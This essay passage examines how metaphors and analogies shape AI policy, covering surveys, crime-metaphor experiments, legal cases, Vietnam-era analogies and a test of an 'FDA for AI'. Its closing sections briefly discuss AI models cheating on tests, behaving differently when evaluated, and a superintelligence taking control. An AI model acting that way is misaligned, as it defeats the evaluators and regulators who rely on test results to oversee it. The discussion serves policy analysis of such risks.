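A sceptic would answer that people choose metaphors to suit the interests and views they already have. A company that wants fewer rules has good reason to talk about a race with China, and someone who is already afraid of AI will sooner compare it to a tiger than to a calculator. In an earlier dispute described in Maas's LawAI review, social media platforms resisted the label "media company" and called themselves technology companies, a choice that can affect which rules apply to them.

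Both views predict that people who call AI a thief will trust it less than people who call it a friend. A survey can show which comparisons people use and how closely these correlate with their attitudes, but finding this pattern wouldn't favor one view over the other.

### What Americans compare AI with

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked Americans for the best metaphor for how AI works, and why it fits. They recruited 12,933 people through the survey platform Prolific, about 1,000 a month for twelve months between May 2023 and August 2024. The sample closely matched the American population in gender, ethnicity, education and age. After discarding unusable answers, including 276 that looked as if a chatbot had written them, they had 11,790 metaphors. A program grouped answers with similar meanings, and the researchers merged the groups into 20 dominant metaphors,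 which cover about nine in ten answers. These are some of them:

| Metaphor | Share of answers | Change over the period |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10% | No clear change |
| Brain | 10% | No clear change |
| Search engine | 9% | Falling |
| Assistant | 8% | Rising |
| Robot | 8% | Rising |
| Computer | 7% | Falling |
| Genie | 4% | No clear change |
| Child | 4% | Rising |
| Animal | 2% | No clear change |
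| God | 1% | Rising |
| Thief | 0.5% | No clear change |

These metaphors have little in common with those in the debate about catastrophic risk. Nuclear weapons are not among the 20, and people who called AI a genie mostly admired its seemingly magical abilities, whereas writers on AI risk use the genie as a warning. One participant compared AI to a tame wolf, which is close to Hinton's tiger cub. But participants were asked how AI works, and they might have given very different answers if asked what AI might do to the world.

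Cheng and colleagues measured how human-like each metaphor made AI sound by using a language model to test whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". "Teacher" counts as human-like, for example, because "He is a teacher" sounds more natural than "It is a teacher". By this measure, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34 per cent over the period. A similar score for warmth rose by 41 per cent, while one for competence fell by 8 per cent.

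Women and non-binary people offered "robot" and "genie" more often than men, who more often said "teacher", "search engine" or "computer". Non-white participants were more likely than white participants to choose "genie" or "god", and they trusted AI more. People over 38 were more likely to call AI a friend.

Metaphors for AI are linked to attitudes towards it, but only weakly. Age, gender, ethnicity, the month of the survey and how much people used AI together explained 12 per cent of the variation in trust and 10 per cent of the variation in willingness to adopt AI. Adding the 20 metaphors explained another 3 per cent for trust and 2 per cent for adoption. Scores for warmth, competence and human-likeness added a further 6 per cent for trust and 5 per cent for adoption. "Thief" was associated with low trust, and "brain" and "god" with high trust.

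Cheng and colleagues say their study cannot support causal conclusions, because they questioned each person only once. Participants also gave their metaphor before answering questions about trust, so calling AI a thief, for example, may have affected their later answers. Something else could also influence both the metaphor and the trust. Mishra and Henriksen point out that chatbots write fluently in the first person and that companies design them to seem warm, which leads people to treat them as minds. If so, a friendlier product would make people more likely both to call AI a friend and to trust it, even if the word "friend" had no effect of its own.

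### Metaphors in the press and in official documents

*Metaphors for AI*, a post on the Making Science Public blog, summarizes recent scholarship. Researchers studying the press have found that journalists compare AI with people, animals and natural forces, and its development with a war, a race or a dance. Researchers found mostly bland metaphors in the EU's AI Act, such as "journey", "war" and "tool". UNESCO's guidance on AI in education describes AI as if it were a person who thinks and advises.

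These analyses concern AI in general. The overview found no academic study of AI safety metaphors such as "guardrails" and "alignment", although politicians and executives use these words constantly. It quotes Jack Stilgoe, a scholar of science policy, who responded to a headline about guardrails on a dangerous path by asking whether it would be better to take a different path.

The AI Act uses some martial language but still imposes extensive duties on AI companies. This counts against the claim that such language leads to deregulation, though one law proves little.

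A later post, Making Science Public's *Observing shifts in metaphors for AI* (2025), describes a move from wonder to criticism. A list from 2024 was full of oracles, wizards and digital assistants, while one from 2025 had funhouse mirrors, snake oil and "theft-tech". But the 2024 list came from public talk and the 2025 list from academic papers, and the blogger compiled and compared them with help from the AI model Claude. The difference may show only that academic writing is more critical of AI than public talk is. Finding out how metaphors affect readers would also take an experiment, because counting them can't show that.

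### Crime as a beast or a virus

The most frequently cited experiments in this debate are about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) had participants read a short report on rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. Half read a version that described crime as a wild beast preying on the city, and half read one that described it as a virus infecting the city, with the same statistics in both. Participants then proposed what Addison should do, and the researchers sorted the answers into enforcement, such as hiring more police and lengthening sentences, and social reform, such as improving schools and reducing poverty.

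In the second experiment, the reports differed by a single word in the opening sentence. In the third, the report contained neither "beast" nor "virus", and participants only named a synonym for one of these words before reading it. In the fourth and fifth, participants chose which of four subjects to investigate, and the table shows how many chose the police or the prisons. The figures for the fifth are calculated from the published counts.

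| Experiment | Favoured enforcement after "beast" | After "virus" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Several metaphorical phrases | 74% | 56% |
| 2. One metaphorical word | 71% | 54% |
| 3. Synonym task, no metaphor | 64% | 65% |
| 4. Choice of subject, metaphor at the start | 40% | 22% |
| 5. Choice of subject, metaphor at the end | 31% | 36% |

In three of the experiments the metaphor made a difference of 17 or 18 percentage points, which Thibodeau and Boroditsky describe as larger than the gap between Democrats and Republicans. It had no effect when it came last. They infer that the metaphor works by organising what people read afterwards, and the third experiment suggests that merely having a beast in mind isn't enough. Few participants noticed any influence, and in the first experiment only 3 per cent named the metaphor as the part of the report that had mattered most to them. In *Natural Language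 Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, they report later experiments in which the effect appeared even among people who could not remember which metaphor they had read.

However, most people in the first two experiments favoured enforcement whichever metaphor they read, as Maas also notes. The size of the effect is also uncertain. For the second experiment, with 246 usable answers, a 95 per cent interval runs from about 5 to 29 points.

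### The replications and the reply

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, doubted that one word could have such a large effect. The rest of the report also described a city whose "defense systems have weakened" and which needed to regain its strength, phrases that suit both a beast and a virus. They therefore compared the original with a version without such phrases. They also added a neutral version in which crime was simply a "problem", to test whether either metaphor had any effect. In two of their four experiments, they asked people for their preferences both before and after reading the report.

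They found no effect of the metaphor in any of the experiments, which had 253, 259, 252 and 1,026 participants. Including the supporting phrases made no difference. In the two experiments that could test it, simply reading about crime increased support for enforcement. On a scale from 0 to 2, where 2 means that both of a person's preferred measures involve enforcement, the average rose from 1.16 to 1.44 among Dutch participants and from 0.75 to 1.15 among Americans.

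Steen and colleagues acknowledge that their first three experiments were too small to rule out a modest effect, and they ran the fourth for that reason. In it, 53 per cent of those who read about a "beast" ranked an enforcement measure first, compared with 55 per cent for "virus" and 56 per cent for "problem". The 95 per cent interval for the difference between "beast" and "virus", calculated from the counts, runs from 10 points fewer people choosing enforcement after "beast" to 5 points more. If "beast" does increase support for enforcement, the effect is probably less than a third of the one first reported.

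The results may differ because Steen and colleagues asked people to rank five measures, whereas participants in the first two 2011 experiments had to suggest their own. A metaphor might affect which idea comes to mind first without changing which one people prefer once they see a list. But participants in the fourth 2011 experiment also saw a list, and the researchers still found an effect, so this explains at most part of the conflict.

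Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) returned to the question seven months later in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*. They reported that American opinion on crime had shifted, that metaphors still influenced people's reasoning about it, and that such research needs up-to-date measures of opinion and carefully controlled materials. This defence is reasonable, because a questionnaire based on old assumptions about which policies count as tough can miss a real effect. However, it comes from the researchers who first found the effect. If the effect depends this much on the year and the wording, it is a poor guide to how a metaphor will affect opinion about AI.

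Yet Mishra and Henriksen, like Maas, cite the 2011 paper as evidence of the power of metaphor, and Cheng and colleagues rely on the same line of research. These three sources on AI are therefore not three independent pieces of evidence for it.

Metaphors could affect opinions about AI more or less than they affect opinions about crime. Most people have firmer opinions about crime than about superintelligence, so a metaphor might influence them more when the subject is AI. But participants in the crime experiments read one metaphor about a city they knew nothing else about, while someone who follows the news about AI sees it compared to an arms race, a tiger cub and a new form of electricity in the same week. These comparisons may cancel each other out.

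### Experiments on AI itself

Some experiments have tested how descriptions of AI affect people. Cheng and colleagues cite 2020 work by Khadpe and others, which found that people prefer AI systems introduced with metaphors that suggest less competence. That result can help a designer decide whether to present a chatbot as an expert or a beginner, but it doesn't show how people would respond to a warning about AI in general.

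In a 2025 study, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They showed people headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms, which remained greater. This counts against the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from present problems. It is weaker evidence about analogies, because people may respond to a headline's claim about extinction rather than to a comparison.

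*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in seven countries that varied features of proposed AI regulations, such as whether they were national or international. People who saw AI as a high risk supported regulation more, while political ideology made no difference. Respondents only modestly preferred international to national rules for AI in workplaces and policing, but their preference was stronger for military AI. A comparison with nuclear weapons might therefore increase support for a treaty simply by making people think of military uses. Researchers could test this by comparing the analogy's effect with that of a plain sentence about military AI.

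None of these studies tested whether comparing AI with an arms race, a bomb or a pandemic changes which policies people support. The crime experiments have problems and concern a different subject, but they are more direct evidence on that question.

### Cyberspace

The evidence on whether analogies change policy consists of cases without a control group. Maas writes that for over a decade the American military treated the internet as a "cyberspace", a domain of conflict like land, sea, air and space. He thinks this expanded the military's role in cybersecurity, supported the creation of US Cyber Command and affected how international law applies to cyber operations. *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*, a summary of his work in The Regulatory Review, makes the more cautious claim that the metaphor "helped justify" the new command.

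The military also had other reasons to act. In 2008 malicious software spread through classified American military networks, and the Pentagon ordered the creation of Cyber Command the following year. The military would probably have strengthened its defences after this whatever it called the network. The metaphor may have had more influence on the form of the response, since calling the network a separate domain suggests that it should have its own command.

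Even this influence had limits, because people used the same word for opposite purposes. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, whom Maas quotes, notes that "cyberspace" can suggest either a completely new frontier or one more jurisdiction under state control. In 1996 the activist John Perry Barlow told governments in *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* that they had no authority there, and the Pentagon later used the same word to organise a command.

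### Data as oil

Comparing data to oil implies that it is a commodity that belongs to whoever extracts it, and that countries will compete for it. Maas points out that this comparison leaves out where data comes from and whether anyone took it improperly. People who instead compare data to sunlight want to share it widely, and those who see it as a public utility favour public investment and new institutions to manage it. Viewing data as a form of labour implies that the people who generate it have a claim to be paid.

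Advertisers paid for personal data, so technology companies would have collected it even without the metaphor "data is the new oil". The metaphor made the practice sound normal and gave politicians a simple reason to worry about falling behind. But it did not stop the European Union from adopting the General Data Protection Regulation in 2016, which gives people rights over data that companies have already collected. In 2017 *The Economist* used the oil comparison, which recalled the break-up of Standard Oil, to argue for new antitrust rules. Since the metaphor could support both the companies and their critics, it can't have determined much by itself.

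### Collage tools and schoolchildren

Lawsuits over generative AI are the clearest examples of people choosing a metaphor to fit their interests, since lawyers know which side they are on before they choose one. According to Maas, artists who sued the makers of image generators called the programs "sophisticated collage tools" that store compressed copies of their work. Critics replied that the models don't store such copies and are more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture. The choice of metaphor matters because a collage may infringe copyright, while measuring a picture probably does not.

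A comment in Making Science Public's post on shifting metaphors explains how the choice of metaphor could affect copyright claims. If AI is a brain, training it is learning, which copyright law does not forbid. The user can claim copyright in what the AI produces if it is instead a tool, like a camera. A company that wanted both results would have to call its product a brain in one case and a tool in the other.

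Judges take such comparisons seriously. In June 2025, in a case against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup compared training a language model on books with teaching schoolchildren to write. Two days later, in a case against Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this comparison because a child cannot produce countless competing works. Both judges still ruled for the company on the training itself, Chhabria largely because the plaintiffs had presented too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. The analogy therefore affected the judges' reasoning more than the immediate results, though that reasoning may matter in later lawsuits.

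Analogies probably have their greatest effect when the law attaches different rules to different categories. Section 230, an American law from 1996, protects websites from liability for what their users post. A chatbot might share some of this protection if it counts as a kind of search engine, but not if it counts as the author of its answers. By contrast, a poll respondent who calls AI a search engine changes nobody's legal duties. Still, the protection depends on who created the content, and a court could decide that without any analogy.

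Maas notes that vivid descriptions of injuries helped campaigners against blinding lasers and landmines, but that similar campaigns against "killer robots" have had less success. The comparison is rough, but if the method was much the same, military demand could plausibly explain the difference, because many armed forces expect more from autonomous weapons than they did from blinding lasers.

### How large the effect might be

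A metaphor's effect on an individual's opinion is probably small in most cases. In studies of metaphors for crime, estimates of the effect range from zero to about 18 points, and an effect of more than 5 points in the expected direction is unlikely given the results of the largest single experiment. In Cheng and colleagues' study of attitudes to AI, metaphors add only 2 or 3 per cent to the explained variation, and some of that must be because people choose metaphors that suit their views. In the policy cases, metaphors seem to have influenced how institutions and lawyers argued and organised themselves more than whether they acted.

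A small effect can still matter, since 5 points would decide many elections. The effect could also grow, because people in the fourth crime experiment looked for information that matched the metaphor they had read. Someone who does this for years might end up with much stronger opinions, but nobody can infer that from a six-minute experiment.

A good experiment on AI would give every participant the same facts and vary only the comparison, such as to an arms race, nuclear weapons, a pandemic or electricity. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point difference, it would need about 1,600 people in each group, compared with about 130 for a 17-point difference. Researchers should ask about specific policies, such as inspections or a pause in training, and ask again a month later. They could then repeat the experiment with legislative staff, who draft the rules and hear these comparisons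 more often than most voters do.

The most important group would read a plain sentence, with no metaphor, stating that several countries are competing to develop AI and that each fears falling behind. "Arms race" conveys both that information and an image. If the plain sentence changes opinion as much as "arms race" does, then people are responding to the rivalry itself, and critics of the label would do better to argue about whether the rivalry is real.

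## Whether an analogy can count as evidence about AI

The phrase "arms race" could be a good or a bad reason to believe something about AI, whether or not it changes how anyone votes. People disagree about how much weight such comparisons deserve. Some would drop most of them and argue directly about how AI systems work. Others think analogies are unavoidable where no track record exists, and propose rules for using them. A more cautious group uses them only to find ideas to test.

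### The case for dropping most AI analogies

Hinton compares AI to a tiger cub, but he could have chosen a golden retriever puppy. Both are appealing when young and much stronger when grown, and a sceptic sees nothing about AI that makes the tiger a more natural choice. If speakers can pick whichever animal suits their view, the comparison shows at most that a danger is possible. The two sides in the evolution dispute also chose different comparisons, one to natural selection and the other to what a brain learns in one lifetime.

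Vivid analogies also bring in details that nobody has argued for. Calling AI "alien" suggests that it shares no history or culture with humans, yet language models learn from human writing and developers shape them to do human jobs. People also check these details unevenly. Someone may reject a comparison with Google Maps because programmers wrote its behaviour by hand, then accept a comparison with a chimpanzee without asking whether it differs from AI in similarly important ways.

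The sceptic accepts analogies as a way to explain ideas, but counts them as evidence only when they are part of a *reference class*, a set of similar past cases that shows how often something happens. To estimate how often powerful creatures turn on the people who raised them, a researcher would have to collect all the relevant cases, including pet dogs such as golden retrievers, before looking at the outcomes. For most purposes, the sceptic prefers evidence about how developers train a system, what the training rewards and how the system behaves in tests.

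Defenders of the tiger analogy reply that people have domesticated only a tiny minority of species, over many generations, so the golden retriever is the less typical animal. The sceptic can answer that breeders select for good behaviour, as training does, whereas nobody has bred tigers to be gentle. This exchange is more useful than either analogy because it raises a question about AI that researchers can study, which is how reliably selection for good behaviour produces good motives.

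Another reply is that direct arguments about future AI also contain analogies. Extrapolating from today's chatbots assumes that future systems will resemble them in the ways that matter. Chatbots are a closer comparison than aliens, but they may also make people more overconfident, because people have detailed expectations of them. A writer who expects AI systems to be born into human society and make friends there is implicitly comparing them to children, and the comparison is harder to criticise because it is unstated.

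The sceptic is right that people can pick analogies that suit their case, which is a good reason to discount a single comparison from someone with a conclusion to defend. But nobody can observe a system that does not exist yet, so some comparison with known cases is hard to avoid.

### When shared relations support a conclusion

Counting similarities is a poor way to judge an analogy. John Stuart Mill thought that if two things agree in nine out of ten known properties, there is a 90 per cent chance that they share the next one. *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objects that nobody can say how to count properties, and that whoever presents the argument chooses which properties to list. Dunn's test of overall resemblance has the same weakness.

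In 1966, the philosopher Mary Hesse set three conditions for an acceptable argument from analogy. First, the source and the target must share observable features. Second, those features must be causally related, in the source, to the feature that the argument attributes to the target, and there must be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of cause could operate in the target. Third, the target must not be known to lack anything essential to the source. For example, physicists once modelled heat conduction on fluid flow. Under the third condition, this analogy became unacceptable when they discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation was central to the theory of fluids.

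Hesse's conditions are a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" in his laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metals. Metal points attracted the fluid, so he predicted that they would also attract lightning. He was right, although he knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and attraction to metal points.

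In 2010, Paul Bartha replaced Hesse's conditions with two of his own. The source must contain a clear connection between the shared features and the feature in the conclusion, and there must be reason to think that the same connection could hold in the target. The second condition rules out any known disanalogy. For example, a mathematician who knows that the square has the largest area of all rectangles with the same perimeter might guess that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with the same surface area. To judge this guess, Bartha would go through the proof for rectangles and check whether everything it uses has a counterpart in three dimensions.

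Analogies used to argue for policies can be tested the same way. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety* gives the example of arguing that governments should regulate AI as they regulate cigarettes, because AI, like cigarettes, might do more harm than good. A defender of this argument first has to explain why governments regulate cigarettes. Doing more harm than good cannot be the whole reason, since that is probably true of gossip too. If the reason is that nicotine is addictive and smoke harms bystanders, the defender has to show that AI does something comparable.

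Bartha's approach also corrects Gentner's preference for systematic analogies. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests something might live on Mars. Mars today is freezing, so it matches Antarctica more systematically than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago. But cold makes life less likely, so ancient Mars is the better candidate. Likewise, an analogy between AI and nuclear weapons can rest on many shared relations and still be weak if some of them count against its conclusion.

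An argument by analogy that meets Bartha's conditions shows only that its conclusion merits investigation. Bartha (2020) also agrees with the philosopher John Norton that analogy has no universal logic. Norton thinks each analogy depends on particular facts about the cases. This view supports much of the sceptic's position, because anyone who defends an analogy for AI on these terms soon has to discuss facts about AI itself.

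*Thinking in Time* (1986), which Richard Neustadt and Ernest May of Harvard wrote for busy officials, recommends listing the similarities and differences between a past case and the present one before relying on the comparison. The Rockefeller Foundation essay recommends much the same for AI. Such a list works best after someone has matched the parts of the two cases. Differences between parts that play the same role then tend to stand out, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Analogy*.

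Neustadt and May also recommend asking what new fact would change one's mind. In 1976 American officials feared that a swine flu virus would cause a pandemic like the one in 1918. Russell Alexander, a professor of public health, asked what evidence would persuade them to stockpile vaccine instead of vaccinating everyone at once. He got no proper answer, and the government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never occurred.

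### Korea and Munich in 1965

The best-known study of analogies in government is Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992), which asked whether analogies to past conflicts shaped the American decision to intervene in Vietnam or merely helped officials justify it. Khong interviewed senior officials and read recently declassified documents, which record what they said when they were not trying to persuade the public. He concluded that three analogies could account for the government's choices: Korea, Munich, and Dien Bien Phu, where the French lost their own war in Vietnam in 1954.

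Khong (2021), in *Beware of Munich*, quotes a note that President Johnson wrote to himself: "To give in = another Munich. If not here—then Thailand." At Munich in 1938, the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, accepted Hitler's demands on Czechoslovakia. Johnson's generation concluded that giving way to a dictator leads to a larger war, and they used that lesson to decide what was at stake in Vietnam, what was right and what would work. Senator Mike Mansfield, an old friend, repeatedly warned Johnson that Vietnam was not another Munich. The lesson was doubtful even before anyone applied it to Vietnam because, as Khong notes, it relies on the unproven assumption that a firmer Britain would have stopped Hitler.

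The Korea analogy was more ambiguous. *Lyndon Johnson expresses doubts about Vietnam War* recounts that in May 1964 Johnson told his adviser McGeorge Bundy he feared Vietnam was turning into another Korea. Both sides of the debate used the comparison over the following year, and NYSEAN's teaching case *Americanizing The Vietnam War* asks students to explain why there were so many contradictory "lessons of Korea".

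George Ball, a senior State Department official, had already identified an important difference between Vietnam and Korea. *Going to War in Vietnam* (American Diplomacy, 2007) quotes his view that the problem in Vietnam was a revolution with anticolonialist overtones, not an overt invasion. In Korea, an army had crossed a border and another army could push it back. Ball told President Kennedy in 1961 that the United States would have 300,000 men in Vietnam within five years, and Kennedy called him "crazier than Hell". By the end of 1966 it had about 385,000 there. Ball had pointed to the French defeat in Vietnam, so an analogy also contributed to one of the best forecasts.

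Private notes are better evidence than speeches that an analogy influenced a decision, although people also rationalize their decisions in private. Khong reports that historical analogies have generally led policymakers astray, but scholars may study disasters more closely than crises that ended well. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Robert Kennedy compared a surprise air strike on Cuba to Pearl Harbor, and the comparison may have helped prevent a strike.

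For AI, the most worrying part of the Vietnam record is that officials heard the right objections in time. Mansfield and Ball pointed out how the cases differed, as Neustadt and May recommend, but this changed little because the president already had an analogy that suggested a remedy. A list of differences is more likely to help if officials draw it up before they settle on a policy.

### How far a comparison can move a belief

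Suppose someone gives a 10 per cent chance that a particular danger from AI is real. On the Effective Altruism Forum, bgarfinkel suggests roughly this figure as a reasonable first reaction to several risks that are hard to analyse. As odds, 10 per cent is 1 to 9. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, multiplies these odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely the new evidence is if the danger is real than if it is not.

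If a comparison is three times likelier to hold when the danger is real, the odds become 3 to 9, or 25 per cent. Each further independent comparison of the same strength multiplies the odds by 3 again:

| Independent comparisons | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| 2 | 9 to 9 | 50% |
| 3 | 27 to 9 | 75% |
| 4 | 81 to 9 | 90% |
| 5 | 243 to 9 | 96% |

Comparisons with gorillas, tigers, aliens, demons and genies are rarely independent evidence, because most rely on the same feature: AI would be more powerful than the people around it. Someone who has taken that feature into account from one comparison learns nothing new from the other four. If one comparison supports a probability of 25 per cent, all five still support 25 per cent. If greater power turns out not to matter, all five fail.

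Analogies are even weaker evidence when speakers select them to support a view. A likelihood ratio of 3 assumes that an alarming comparison would be harder to find if AI were safe. If a speaker could find five such comparisons whether or not AI is safe, the ratio is 1, and a 10 per cent probability that AI is dangerous stays at 10 per cent. The same reasoning applies to reassuring comparisons. One with a ratio of one third lowers the probability from 10 per cent to about 4 per cent, and cancels out an alarming one with a ratio of 3.

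The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the more basic problem that the facts in an analogy are usually already known. Everyone knew what had happened to gorillas before they thought about AI. If the initial 10 per cent already reflects that knowledge, being reminded of gorillas is no reason to move to 25 per cent. One solution is to use analogies only to set the starting probability. A newcomer to the debate might then reasonably learn something from the gorilla problem, but people who have argued about AI for years should hardly change their minds when they hear it again.

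New observations of the system an analogy draws on avoid this problem. Physicists cannot examine a black hole up close, but they can build laboratory systems, sometimes called "dumb holes", that obey similar equations. Dardashti and two colleagues argued in 2017 that observations of these systems can count as evidence about real black holes. Critics answered that nobody knows whether the shared equations describe black holes. Experiments on today's AI models support conclusions about superintelligence in much the same way. They are open to the same doubt, because developers may build a superintelligence by other methods.

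### Analogies as a source of hypotheses

In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing compounds meant to relieve spasms. One of them, meperidine, made mice curl their tails into an S, which researchers had seen only with morphine. He guessed that meperidine might also relieve pain, and tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people showed that it did. Schaumann got the idea from the analogy with morphine, but the evidence for it came from the tests. Franklin likewise wrote "Let the experiment be made" at the end of his list of similarities.

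Hatz's claim that nuclear history is useful even where it differs from AI fits this approach. So does the view of Carroll and Sørensen (2024), who accept that many logicians consider analogy a weak form of argument but look for ways it could help managers develop better arguments.

Analogies are harder to keep out of the evidence than this approach suggests, because researchers cannot test every idea. Schaumann tested for pain relief because the tails made it seem more likely than other effects, so he was already treating the analogy as some evidence. Darwin did the same when he wrote that the analogy with domestic breeding helped to make natural selection probable "in some very slight degree". A bad analogy can also waste years of research. In the nineteenth century, some physicists thought that atoms gave off light as tuning forks give off sound, and they searched the spectra for matching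 patterns. Quantum theory later gave an entirely different explanation.

Using analogies only to suggest hypotheses works well for claims about existing models, such as the claim that they cheat on tests, because researchers can check them. It works less well for the claim that a superintelligence would take control, since nobody could safely run that experiment. Governments have to decide how to respond to such claims without experimental evidence, and may have to judge them by plausibility alone.

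### A test, applied to the licensing of medicines

The useful parts of these approaches can be combined into five steps:

1. State the conclusion precisely enough that it could be false.
2. Name the relation in the source that carries the conclusion.
3. Look for a difference that breaks this relation.
4. Try a rival source and see whether it leads to the same conclusion.
5. Derive a prediction that somebody could check.

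The proposal for "an FDA for AI" is a good candidate for this test. It is named after the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines in the United States, and it concludes that governments could keep most seriously dangerous models away from the public by requiring developers to pass trials before release. The Rockefeller essay objects that AI is a general-purpose technology and not a distinct set of products, but licensing, like arms control, could be limited to the most capable models.

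The analogy with drug trials depends on trial results predicting what happens after approval. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers a particular side effect, the true rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, at 95 per cent confidence. This inference requires that later patients take the same drug, that they use it roughly as the trial did, and that the drug acts the same way whether or not anyone is watching. Drug testing has a good but imperfect record. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, refused to approve thalidomide without better evidence, and the United States had far fewer of the birth defects that the drug caused elsewhere. But the painkiller Vioxx passed its trials and was sold for five years before its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks.

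All three requirements can fail for AI. A tablet contains the same molecule years after its trial, whereas developers update AI models after testing and customers train them further. The insecure-code experiment showed that training on a few thousand examples can change a model's behaviour far beyond the subject of those examples. Regulators could require new tests after each important change, much as drug makers need approval for major changes in manufacturing. But retesting would not work for a model whose weights anyone can download and alter.

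Customers can also give a model new tools. A developer might obtain a licence for a chatbot that only writes text, and a customer might then let it run programs and send money. This is partly similar to medicine, where doctors prescribe drugs for unapproved uses and patients combine drugs. A regulator could license a model together with specified tools, but this would require many more applications.

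The most serious difference is that a model may behave differently when it is being tested, which Hinton calls the "Volkswagen effect". Drug researchers often hide from patients and doctors who is receiving the real drug, because people who know may behave differently or report different symptoms. They don't have to hide the trial from the drug, but AI evaluators would have to hide it from the model, and nobody can yet do that reliably. The comparison depends on inferring behaviour outside the trial from behaviour in it, but if a model recognises its tests, 3,000 clean runs set no limit on how often it misbehaves elsewhere.

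The licensing of doctors is a competing analogy that handles this difference better. Doctors keep learning after their exams, acquire new instruments and may take more care when an examiner is present. Medical authorities therefore require a period of supervised practice, investigate complaints and can withdraw a licence. This analogy also supports testing AI systems before release, but with oversight continuing afterwards. It is weaker on scale, because a bad doctor harms one patient at a time, while thousands of copies of a model can make the same mistake at once. An AI regulator would therefore have to withdraw licences much faster than a medical board does.

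The two sources lead to different predictions. If models are like medicines, a model should fail as often in use as it does in trials. Evaluators could check this by comparing how often several released models went beyond their assigned task in pre-release tests and in records of real work of similar difficulty. They should repeat the comparison after customers have added tools or trained the models further. If the rates stay close, regulators can place a good deal of trust in a licence based on trials. If models fail several times as often in use, regulators should issue short, provisional licences and renew them only on evidence from real use.
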